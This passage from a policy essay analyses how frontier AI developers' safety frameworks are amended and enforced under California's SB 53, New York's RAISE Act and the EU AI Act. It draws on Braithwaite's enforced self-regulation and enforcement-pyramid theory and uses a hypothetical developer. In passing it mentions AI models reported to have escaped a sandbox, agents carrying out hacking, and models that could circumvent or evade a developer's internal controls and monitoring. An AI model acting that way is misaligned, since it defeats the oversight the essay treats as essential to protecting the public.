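Anthropic also revises the policy more often than it used to. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be a sign of care in a fast-moving field, and the dates do not show which revisions, if any, loosened the policy. But an outsider who wanted to hold Anthropic to its policy during the 2026 period had to study a new version about every five weeks.

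The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that regularly rates nine leading AI companies, found in its most recent index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger levels. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding in July 2026. "Weakened" could mean that a company deleted a promise or only softened its wording, so the finding gives little indication of how much the promises changed.

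An amendment's effects can also go unnoticed for a while. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that long-range autonomy, previously one of the main dangers it tracked, would become a "Research Category". It said it did not yet understand the risk well enough to measure it rigorously. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly objected to the change and warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of amendments, which it called incomplete. Ten months later, OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though the company still had no proper threshold or test for that capability.

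Some frameworks let the developer relax required safeguards without amending the text. OpenAI's allows this if another company releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own protections would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

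#### What the laws do about amendments

SB 53 does little to restrain such changes, because it sets no standard for the justification a developer must publish. Anthropic publicly explained its new policy on the day it took effect, and the statute gives the Attorney General no way to object that a rival's behaviour is a bad reason for dropping a promise.

SB 53 may not apply to the document in question. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework". A company could publish a modest framework to satisfy the statute and keep a separate, more ambitious policy. Breaking the ambitious policy would not breach the company's duty to comply with the modest one, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still cover what it said about both. OpenAI's two frameworks raise the same problem, since a court would first have to decide whether SB 53 makes both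 binding or, if only one, which.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because even a signatory that deletes a pledge to pause may go ahead only if it judges the model's risks acceptable, and the Commission can overrule that judgment under the AI Act. An official would have good grounds to reject competition as a justification, because a rival's carelessness does not make Northgate's model safer. No known decision has tested this.

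### The incentive to promise little

The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had written a fairly specific requirement five months before SB 53 became law. A lawyer drafting the same clause today might well advise the company to replace "require" with "consider", because a cautious developer may limit what it promises even if it tests thoroughly.

A developer can also promise less by defining the danger narrowly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would fall within the statute's definition, but OpenAI did not design its thresholds around a harm of that size. The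 company says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms, and its newer framework may have closed the gap.

Researchers have begun to measure how much the frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scores each document separately on a long list of criteria, using a scale from 0 to 100 percent:

- 0 percent if the developer does not mention the matter;
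- 10 percent if it barely acknowledges it;
- 25 percent if it gives limited information;
- 50 percent if it has a structured approach with important gaps;
- 75 percent if it gives substantial detail and the gaps are minor.

The steps are smaller near the ends of the scale because the difference between saying nothing and saying very little is easy to miss. On a criterion about testing before release, Northgate's promise to have two outside teams test for 200 hours each might earn 50 or 75 percent, while its rival's promise of "such testing as it considers appropriate" would probably earn 10 percent.

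This method suits publish-and-follow laws quite well, because it gives higher scores for the detail that an enforcer needs to prove a breach. But it scores documents, so a developer could get 75 percent for a procedure it never carries out.

The study appeared a month before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline. If researchers applied the same criteria in 2027 and found lower scores, that would give a good deal of support to the fear that legal liability makes frameworks thinner. The retreat from promises to pause cannot establish that liability has this effect, because Anthropic attributed its decision to competition and the lack of consensus about risks, not to liability.

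There is also some evidence against this fear. OpenAI wrote its newer framework after SB 53 took effect and with regulators in mind, yet apparently still promised something specific, a numbered tier for each of four risks. The EU's Code already required such tiers. It seems that a law can get a definite promise from a developer if it states what the promise must cover.

### How the law could hold developers to their words

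Defenders of publish-and-follow laws can answer that courts need not accept a developer's interpretation of its own framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and the developer drafts the framework. But they also tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, so that people can know in advance what is forbidden. Nobody yet knows which practice courts would follow under SB 53.

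A court could instead interpret a clause by its purpose, an approach Black counts among the marks of principles-based regulation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the safeguards were meant to stop a model from defeating OpenAI's own controls. This purpose helps OpenAI somewhat, because a model that cannot act for long without direction is less able to defeat those controls. It also helps the Midas Project, because a company that cannot measure autonomy has more reason to take precautions against it. The parties would then argue about the evidence instead of the grammar of a table, which would be an improvement, but the judge would have to understand the evidence.

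The ban on misleading statements covers some conduct that vague wording would otherwise protect. If Northgate's rival announced that outside experts had "rigorously tested" a model when none had seen it, the statement would be unlawful whatever the framework contained. The state's suit over Hugging Face similarly calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The ban constrains a candid company much less. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge, and OpenAI set out its reading of the disputed clause in the system card, so it would be hard to show that either had misled anyone on these points.

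Legislators could also write the most important requirements themselves. Johnston called SB 53's floor very low, and OpenAI has since proposed raising it. Besides the monitoring duty described earlier, the company asked California to strengthen protections against frontier models circumventing a developer's internal security controls, Engadget reported. A statutory duty of this kind would have covered much of the same ground as the disputed clause about misalignment, and OpenAI could not have amended it or settled its meaning by explaining what the company had intended. As with other rules, the drawback is that the legislature might require a safeguard that soon becomes obsolete.

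Outside standards, which SB 53 already requires frameworks to address, could give even loose promises a definite meaning. Suppose a recognised standard had defined long-range autonomy as completing, without help and in at least half of attempts, tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. The parties to the February dispute could then have argued over a test result. A judge could also apply a phrase such as "appropriate testing" more like "reasonable speed", by comparing what the developer did with what the standard recommends. But a standard that merely records common practice will weaken when that practice does. If the leading companies have all softened their promises to pause, a court that uses industry practice to interpret "appropriate" will arrive at a weaker requirement than it would have in 2024.

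The most useful ruling would decide whose reading of an unclear clause counts. If the developer's explanation at release is enough, the developer can answer almost any charge with a note in its system card, and its framework will bind it only where the wording is unambiguous. If the court asks how an informed outsider would have read the clause before the release, a developer that wants to depart from that reading will have to amend its framework before releasing the model. The court might also have to decide which version applies between an amendment and its publication.

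Researchers could use the record of amendments to answer the question without a court. They could compare every version of each framework, mark the clauses that became looser or stricter, and set the dates of those changes beside the dates of releases and test results. If, for example, five developers loosened 40 clauses in three years, and 30 of the changes came within a month before the release of a model that would have breached the old wording, the developers would be changing their frameworks to fit their products. If developers instead delayed releases or repaired faults to satisfy clauses that they could have deleted, their promises would be binding them in practice, whatever the statute allows. Anthropic's decision of February 2026 supports the pessimists, but how strongly depends on whether the company was developing a model that would have triggered the old pledge.

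## Enforced self-regulation and the enforcement pyramid

If an official had to approve changes to a developer's safety framework, the developer could not loosen it one day and release a model the next. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposed a scheme for controlling corporate crime in which this kind of official approval is central. Ten years later, Braithwaite and Ian Ayres published a theory of how officials should respond when a company misbehaves. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code each contain some parts of the scheme and the theory but lack others.

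### Braithwaite's scheme

Braithwaite, a criminologist, thought that governments could never afford enough inspectors and that companies could often inspect themselves better. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. A company's inspectors can also set traps. One manager slipped weak samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them.

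But managers can ignore their own inspectors when the advice is expensive. Braithwaite's scheme tries to prevent this while leaving most of the work to the company:

1. The government compels each company to write rules suited to its own business.
2. A public agency approves the rules or returns them as too lax, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. It may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.
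3. The company sets up an independent compliance group, which monitors whether staff follow the rules.
4. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, and keep some capacity to inspect the company directly.
5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who keeps quiet commits a crime.
6. The state can punish the company for breaking its own approved rules.

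Under this scheme, an official could have refused the clause in which Northgate's rival promised only "such testing as it considers appropriate". If Northgate's compliance director insisted that the second team finish its 200 hours and the chief executive released the model anyway, the director would have to report this or risk prosecution. The chief executive would know that before deciding. Braithwaite expected managers to give way in most such cases, because a public fight would cost them more than giving way. He cites Allied Chemical, which earned $600,000 a year from the chemical Kepone but eventually lost almost $30 million over illegal discharges of it into a river.

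The group's routine reports would stay confidential, because a director who expected outsiders to read them would write less frankly. The company would lose that confidentiality only if it ignored the advice.

#### Precedents

Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982. American coal mine operators wrote plans for supporting their mines' roofs, a federal agency approved the plans, and courts punished departures from them. After a roof fall killed a miner, one mine official received 60 days in prison for ignoring an approved plan. Chrysler was penalised for departing from the specifications in its approved application to sell cars. It argued that the cars' emissions were still within federal limits, but an appeal court upheld the penalty. Similarly, an AI developer that skipped a promised test could not defend itself by arguing that its model turned out to be harmless.

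The closest precedent for SB 53 is a rule on oil spills. Companies that handled oil had to write a plan for preventing spills and faced penalties of $5,000 a day for not following it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only after a spill. A professional engineer had to certify beforehand that the plan followed good engineering practice, whereas California does not require anyone outside the company to certify a safety framework.

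| Part of Braithwaite's scheme | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company writes its own rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Agency approves or returns them | No | No, though DIGIT is to review them | No, though the Commission can overrule decisions made under them |
| Law sets a minimum standard of safety | No | No | Yes, in general terms |
| Independent internal group monitors compliance | Framework must describe the company's governance | Same, in detail | Code prescribes how the company judges risks |
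| Compliance director must report being overruled | No, though some employees have protection if they report | No | No |
| State punishes breach of the company's rules | Yes | Yes | Only if the company has also breached the AI Act |

California and New York require AI developers to write their own safety frameworks and penalize them for violations, but neither state requires a regulator to approve the frameworks first. The EU reviews the frameworks later instead of approving them in advance.

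#### What approval would cost

Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that one person could process most plans in a couple of days, and that unusual plans took up to 30. If eight developers each submitted one framework a year, and each framework took 30 days to review, the work would occupy roughly one official. If each developer submitted ten versions a year, the work would take 2,400 working days, or about 11 officials. That is still a small agency, but mining officials had established engineering standards to apply, and a framework for frontier AI might take far longer than 30 days to judge properly.

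Braithwaite admitted that companies would write rules to escape the spirit of the law, and that their lawyers would study the wording more carefully than any official. He had no satisfactory answer except that companies evade every kind of regulation, and that he suspected simple rules written for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated general ones. He also argued that some limits, such as the maximum amount of dust in a coal mine, should be national and nonnegotiable, because local agreements would be too dangerous. A limit on how much help a model may give in making a pathogen seems to be the same kind of limit, but SB 53 leaves it to each developer.

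### The two pyramids

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) start from the fact that companies obey the law for different reasons. Some calculate whether breaking it would be profitable. Many want to be law-abiding, and the same manager may feel both motives at different times. Companies that calculate will exploit an official who only persuades, but an official who treats everyone as a criminal will offend the law-abiding companies and teach them to resist.

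They therefore advise officials to start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. Their example of a pyramid of sanctions has six levels:

1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil penalty;
4. criminal prosecution;
5. suspension of the company's licence;
6. permanent loss of the licence.

The pyramid's shape represents how often officials use each response. Most cases should end at the wide base, and very few should reach the top. Officials should also forgive a company that starts to cooperate and return to milder responses, so that it has a reason to cooperate.

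A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and starts with self-regulation. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. The threat of a harsher regime gives trade associations a reason to discipline their own members. SB 53 lies between self-regulation and enforced self-regulation, because the state punishes developers for breaking their promises but does not approve the promises themselves. The EU's AI Act goes further because it imposes a general safety duty.

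#### Why officials need the levels in between

A regulator whose only serious sanction is drastic may be as powerless as one with no sanctions. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such a regulator to a country that has nuclear weapons but no army. For example, if an agency's only serious sanction is to take a television station off the air, the public will not let the agency use it for an ordinary breach, and the station knows this.

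The sanctions at the top of the pyramid still matter, because a warning letter is more persuasive when the company knows what will happen if it keeps refusing to comply. Officials do not have to mention the final sanction, and usually should not, since open threats tend to make managers feel less responsible and more intent on winning the argument. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Staff at nursing homes and mines often told them privately about hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix.

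A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Its data could not show whether those regulators achieved more than others, so the claim that a taller pyramid produces more cooperation remains a plausible hypothesis.

Small penalties may do harm when regulators have no heavier ones to escalate to. Ayres and Braithwaite criticise the American workplace safety agency for "flea-bite fines", which annoyed companies enough to destroy cooperation but did not frighten them. British water pollution inspectors also had only trivial fines available, but they managed for a time by making prosecution sound terrible. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this bluff would last in the United States, where companies are readier to go to court. A frontier developer with ample money for lawyers would be likely to challenge it.

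#### Public-interest groups

Regular contact between officials and a few companies helps the two sides trust each other, but it also makes it easier for the companies to win the officials over. Among the 96 Australian agencies, those that avoided prosecuting companies tended to regulate few companies in a single industry, to send the same inspectors repeatedly and to recruit many of them from that industry. An AI regulator would probably have most of these features.

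Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, have a seat when the regulator and the company negotiate, and be able to sue or prosecute if the regulator does not. Other groups could compete for the seat, which would discourage the chosen group from becoming too friendly with the company. According to the summary on John Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* page, money will capture and corrupt regulation if no third party takes part.

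The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, has none of these rights under SB 53. It can read only what OpenAI publishes, has no right to join negotiations, and cannot sue to enforce the framework. A legislature could let only groups whose staff have security clearance see sensitive test results, but fewer groups would then be able to compete for the seat at negotiations.

### When cooperation holds

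The political scientist John Scholz argued for this kind of enforcement by modelling it as a game, and Ayres and Braithwaite reproduce his figures for a factory that emits sulphur. In each round, the firm chooses whether to comply or evade, and the regulator chooses whether to punish the firm or to persuade it and overlook technical faults.

| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
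| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; 100 tons of sulphur removed | Firm pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If they play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes another 25 tons by punishing, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the regulator punishes, which costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons. Both would have preferred a cost of $2 million and 100 tons removed, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

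Repetition can solve it. Suppose the regulator plays "tit for tat", which means that it persuades in the first round and afterwards responds to whatever the firm did in the round before. A firm that evades once saves $1 million. If it complies again in the next round, the regulator is still punishing it for the last one, so it pays $4 million instead of $2 million and loses $2 million. Let *d* be the value to the firm today of a dollar in the next round. It will be less than one if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Evasion does not pay if

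2*d* ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 0.5.

The result is the same if the firm evades permanently. It saves $1 million now and loses $1 million in every later round, and those losses are worth at least $1 million today whenever *d* is at least 0.5. The threshold is the same for the regulator, so neither side gains by abandoning cooperation if both care enough about the future.

This calculation assumes that the regulator notices every evasion. If it notices only a proportion *p* of them, the expected loss in the next round falls, and the condition becomes

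2*pd* ≥ 1.

With *d* at 0.9, the regulator has to notice at least 56 percent of evasions. If it notices fewer than half, cooperation fails however patient the firm is. A heavier sanction lowers the share it has to notice. If punishment cost the firm an extra $20 million instead of $2 million, the condition would be 20*pd* ≥ 1, and noticing about 6 percent of evasions would be enough. A tall pyramid is therefore most useful to a regulator that notices few evasions, provided that companies believe it would use the sanctions at the top.

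Two features of frontier AI make cooperation harder to sustain than in Scholz's example. First, a developer that thinks its survival depends on its next model may care little about later rounds, which lowers *d*. Second, a single evasion by a developer could in principle cause a catastrophe that no later punishment would repair, whereas a factory that evades for a year emits some extra sulphur and the regulator can then respond.

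### What the AI laws put at each level

| Response | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Possible, but no agency has the task | DIGIT can try it | AI Office can try it |
| Formal demand or warning | No procedure for a weak framework | No procedure for a weak framework | Commission can demand documents and access |
| Order to correct a practice | None in SB 53 | None on safety | Commission can require compliance and safeguards |
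| Financial penalty | Yes, with a fixed maximum | Yes, with a higher maximum for repeat breaches | Yes, in proportion to turnover |
| Halt to a model | None in SB 53 | None on safety grounds | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Loss of a licence | No licence exists | Registration is compulsory, but with no procedure for revoking it on safety grounds | No licence exists |

SB 53 provides only one real level of the enforcement pyramid, a suit for a penalty. If Northgate ignores a friendly letter, the Attorney General's next step under the Act is to sue, and if Northgate pays the penalty and carries on, he can only sue again. He may be able to get a court order under another law, as the state is trying to do in its suit over the Hugging Face breach. But because the Act itself lacks the pyramid's middle levels, neither side can be sure that a court will grant such an order.

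New York adds an agency that can talk to developers and a larger penalty for a second breach. The state's registration rule is not a real top level of the pyramid, because registration does not depend on safety.

The EU has nearly the whole range of enforcement measures. Recalling a model that thousands of businesses depend on might be as hard as closing the television station, but the Commission can try milder measures first, such as restricting one dangerous use while leaving the model available for others.

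#### The penalties in proportion

Suppose Northgate announces a revenue "run rate" of $20 billion. AI companies often publish such figures, which are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. No auditor has checked the figure, and it can be well above the company's revenue over the past year.

At that rate, Northgate takes in about $55 million a day. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and the EU's equals about 11 days. If sales grew so quickly that the company's audited turnover for the year was $12 billion, the EU's maximum would be $360 million instead of $600 million. Even for a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, California's maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

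A company that thinks only about money compares the gain from a breach with the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose Northgate can release its model two weeks earlier by skipping the rest of its tests, and that this raises its revenue during those weeks by 1 percent, or about $7.7 million. If it expects a one in four chance of the maximum penalty, the expected penalty is $250,000 in California and $150 million in the EU, using the run rate. California's penalty would not deter this breach even if Northgate were certain to pay it.

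The result depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 30 days as a separate violation, California's maximum penalty would rise to $30 million, which would deter the breach if the chance of paying were above about one in four. It would take 600 violations to match the EU's maximum.

This arithmetic probably understates the harm a lawsuit would do to a company. In interviews, executives whose companies had been through public scandals said they cared deeply about their own and their companies' reputations, even when the scandal had not reduced profits. Ayres and Braithwaite regard bad publicity as a sanction in itself. Allied Chemical's losses, including fines, legal fees and settlements, show how far the total can exceed the profit from a single product. Still, a state that relies on bad publicity alone has no further step to take against a company that no longer cares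 about its reputation.

### Criticisms and tests

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that the pyramid improved on the old debate over whether to punish or persuade, but they doubt that officials should always start at the bottom. Where a risk is potentially catastrophic, an official may have to go straight to a severe measure. If someone discovers that a released model gives working instructions for a pathogen, spending three weeks on letters to the company would be far too slow. Other scholars reply that officials should persuade first where they can, because companies that think they are being treated fairly are more willing to comply. For AI, the sensible compromise is probably for officials to choose their first measure based on the danger and later ones based on how the company behaves.

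Baldwin and Black also point out that regulators find it difficult to move back down the pyramid, from penalties to persuasion. A company that has just paid a large fine may not welcome friendly advice from the regulator that imposed it. Competition or industry culture may also influence companies much more than regulators do, in which case escalating from letters to penalties will have little effect. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause suggests that competition has this kind of influence on AI developers.

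Their larger complaint is that the pyramid tells officials what to do about a breach they have found, but little about how to find one. British fisheries inspectors could examine only a small share of boats and landings, and nobody could determine how many breaches they missed. Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to respond to five things besides a company's compliance:

- how the company works and thinks;
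- the other institutions around the regulator;
- the different ways in which regulatory tools operate, and how they affect each other;
- the regulator's own performance;
- changes in any of these.

This is good advice, but it is hard for an agency to follow. California would find the fourth item especially hard, because a low number of lawsuits under SB 53 could mean either that developers are complying or that the state is missing their breaches.

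The theory is popular, but Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that scholars had rarely tested it as a whole, although they had built it from a good deal of evidence. Nielsen and Parker distinguished two versions. In the "tit for tat" version, officials match their response to the company's behaviour, as in Scholz's game. The other version draws on restorative justice, in which offenders acknowledge and repair the harm they have done.

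Parker and Nielsen studied Australia's competition regulator and found that businesses that saw it as a threat managed their compliance somewhat differently. Businesses that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes. This supports the theory's central claim, but the finding rests on businesses' perceptions, and those that already took compliance seriously may have been more inclined to think the regulator fair. Only a minority saw the regulator as responsive at all, so even an established agency may fail to convey the combination of firmness and fairness that the theory depends on.

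*Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) suggests a possible explanation, that escalation works only if the regulator has the institutional capacity to bring the law into line with what companies consider morally right. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the AI laws well. Developers and their critics still disagree about which safeguards are reasonable, so a developer punished for breaking a rule may feel unlucky rather than guilty.

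None of these tests concerned AI developers, and most of the theory's examples come from industries where an inspector can find hazards by visiting, for instance by talking to the residents of a nursing home. An inspector who visits a data centre learns almost nothing about whether the model running there is safe.

### Completing the pyramid

California could add the levels missing from its present law without copying the EU's. Officials could first send the developer a private notice identifying a failing, and publish it if the developer does not respond within, say, 14 days. They could then order the developer to correct the practice, with a penalty for each day of delay. The next level could be a fine, with a maximum that depends on the developer's revenue. At the top, an official could briefly suspend the release or internal use of one model, and a judge would have to confirm the suspension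 within days. In an emergency, officials could use this power first.

If Northgate had stopped its testing at 90 hours, a notice might be enough to make it finish. If it refused, the daily penalty would remove any profit from the early release. Officials would suspend the model only if they also had reason to think it dangerous. At each stage, the company would know the next sanction and how to avoid it.

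But stronger sanctions alone would give developers more reason to promise little, and an order to obey an empty framework achieves nothing. A legislature that raises the penalties therefore also needs to give someone the power to return a framework that falls below a public minimum, restoring a step that came near the beginning of Braithwaite's scheme. New York could build on DIGIT's reviews to do this. The EU would gain more from a penalty for broken promises and a larger role for outside groups.

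Braithwaite's compliance director would be the cheapest addition in all three places, costing the state almost nothing. Each developer would name one person who would face prosecution for failing to tell the authorities when managers overrule a safety recommendation. The authorities would then learn about the decisions that a developer is least likely to publish.

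## Whether the enforcers can see and judge what developers do

A compliance director's warning helps only if the officials who receive it can understand it and act on it. The case for broad duties under close oversight also depends on an enforcer that can get information before anyone is hurt, judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and act in time to prevent harm. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder than checking whether the developer applied the ones it promised.

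Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, plans to release a model on 1 June, and one of its two outside teams stops in mid-May after 90 of its 200 hours. Capable officials would hear of this in May and know enough about testing to ask what the team had left undone. They might learn that nobody had yet tried the model with a search tool, and could then delay the release until the team had finished. Officials who have to wait for a trial in the autumn can only punish Northgate, however well they understand the tests. Legal powers are not enough either. The FSA had plenty of them, but its supervisors hardly ever met Northern Rock's managers.

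### California

SB 53 gives the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, no right to inspect a developer, but he has a general power to issue investigative subpoenas. He used it on OpenAI in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. A subpoena works best when officials already know what to ask for, and a company that resists can force them to go to court. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*), while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Any information the subpoena produces will come too late to prevent the harm that prompted it.

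The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, put Bonta's department at 6,093 positions in the proposed budget for 2026–27, with $691 million for legal services. Those totals cover all of the department's work and do not show how many people deal with frontier AI. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI is a better clue, because it lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. Eight lawyers can run a large case, but they would struggle to watch every frontier developer as well. The list also does not show how many engineers or biologists they can consult.

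In February 2026 Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In The Standard's version of the interview, he described it as "beefing up" the office's own expertise. His examples were sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and chatbots that discuss sex or suicide with young people. An investigator who is good at such cases may know nothing about testing whether a model gives help with pathogens.

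The programme may also depend on who is Attorney General. CalMatters' *SB 69* describes a bill that would have required the Attorney General to build expertise in AI, but a committee held it back in August 2025. The legislature was considering a similar bill when Bonta gave the interview. Without such a law, a successor with other priorities could close the programme.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. It must set up a way for developers and the public to submit them, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The office manages the state's response to all kinds of disasters, and the California Senate Budget Committee listed about $3 billion and 1,914 positions for it in the proposed 2026–27 budget. As with Bonta's department, the total does not show how many of its staff can understand a technical report about an AI model.

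This office receives developers' regular summaries of risk from internal use of their models, the closest thing California has to early information. But it cannot sue a developer or order it to change anything. If a summary suggested that Northgate's models had begun to evade the company's monitoring, someone in the office would have to recognise the danger and persuade another part of the government to act. SB 53 gives neither this office nor the officials who can sue the task of judging whether safeguards are adequate.

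### New York

New York gives more of the work to a single office, DIGIT. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, described it to legislators as "a stand-alone office supported by DFS", the state's Department of Financial Services, which she heads. Her account of the office's purpose included no headcount or budget. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* identifies the first full-time employee as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. It reports that more staff would follow within weeks or months, and that DFS employees with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. Developers pay the cost of administering the Act, so DIGIT may be easier to expand than an office that depends on general taxes.

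DFS has built a team for an unfamiliar technology before. Asrow told legislators that during her four years in charge of its research and innovation division, the department tripled the staff who regulate virtual currencies, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. This is her account of her own work, and money collected does not prove that customers were safer. More importantly, DFS licenses and examines virtual currency companies. DIGIT can do neither with AI developers, so even an equally good team there would have fewer ways to check what they do.

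DIGIT's routine information also arrives slowly. If Northgate began to use a risky new model inside the company on 2 January, it would report on the first quarter by 30 April, almost four months later. Northgate would report a critical safety incident sooner, but few events count as one until somebody has been hurt. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

Officials would have learned much more under the law as New York's legislature first passed it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains that developers would have had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and to give the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. DIGIT could use its power to make rules about reporting to recover some of this information.

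New York will rely partly on the new research centre at Binghamton University for technical judgment. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and they can use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The centre will also study matters such as privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, so not all of the scientists will work on catastrophes. Even so, the centre could give DIGIT access to more expertise than the office could hire in its first few years.

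According to Engadget, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which is a serious limit. Its scientists could try Northgate's model with a search tool on 1 June, the day of the release, and within a fortnight they might find the fault that Northgate's testers missed. By then, anyone else could have found it too. The centre's evidence would help the state's Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review. But it would not help anyone stop the release, because neither DIGIT nor the centre can see what happens inside a developer beforehand.

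### The EU's AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office "employs more than 140 staff members". She added that more than 40 of them work in the safety unit and that most of those have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). Many of the others do different work, since the office also has units for robotics, health and innovation, according to the Commission's website. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the compliance and safety units have 71 people between them and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027.

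Whether this is enough depends on what the staff have to do. If the safety unit's 40 people divided their time equally among eight developers, each developer would have five, at most half as many as the FSA planned for a major British bank after the crisis. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by Pour Demain that found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all its new posts and nobody leaves, it will have about 111.

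The EU AI Office may not fill its vacancies quickly. When it had about 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had attracted people from Oxford, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute but had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts has begun to meet. The panel partly makes up for the small staff because it can alert the office to systemic risks that officials have overlooked.

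Under the AI Act, officials can start by demanding information from a provider under Article 91. If they still cannot tell from the answers whether the provider complies, or if they want to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model under Article 92, which can include access to its source code. Before August 2026 the office could only ask for such cooperation. The parliamentary question to Virkkunen followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model.

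The news site Forkast reports that on 29 August 2026, less than a month after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. If that is correct, European officials questioned a whole industry as a matter of routine, whereas Bonta's subpoena followed an attack. The usefulness of the requests now depends on how well officials read the answers. Thirty long replies could occupy 71 people for months, and they will have to divide their attention between copyright and safety.

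The office also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, from businesses that build on a model, and from whistleblowers who work with the model's provider. In Northgate's case, an engineer could use the whistleblower channel to tell the office in mid-May that the second team had stopped, and the office could send Northgate a binding question before 1 June.

The AI Office's main weakness is its slowness. A signatory of the Code of Practice can send its Model Report on the day it releases the model, so officials may not begin reading the report until customers can already use the model. A request for information, an evaluation and an order each take time, and Northgate may dispute each one. The AI Office can probably act before a slowly growing danger causes harm, but would have difficulty stopping a particular release at two weeks' notice.

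### Borrowing capability from outsiders

A state that lacks experts can require developers to let private experts examine what they do. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 but otherwise resembles the laws of California and New York.

The Paypers calls them "safety compliance audits", which suggests that auditors would mainly compare what a developer did with what it promised. That would be an improvement, because an auditor inside the company could count the hours each Northgate team worked, which no outsider can do now. It would not help when a framework promises as little as the one from Northgate's rival. Annual audits are also slow. If Northgate cut its testing short in May and the auditor arrived in January, the model would have been on sale for seven months.

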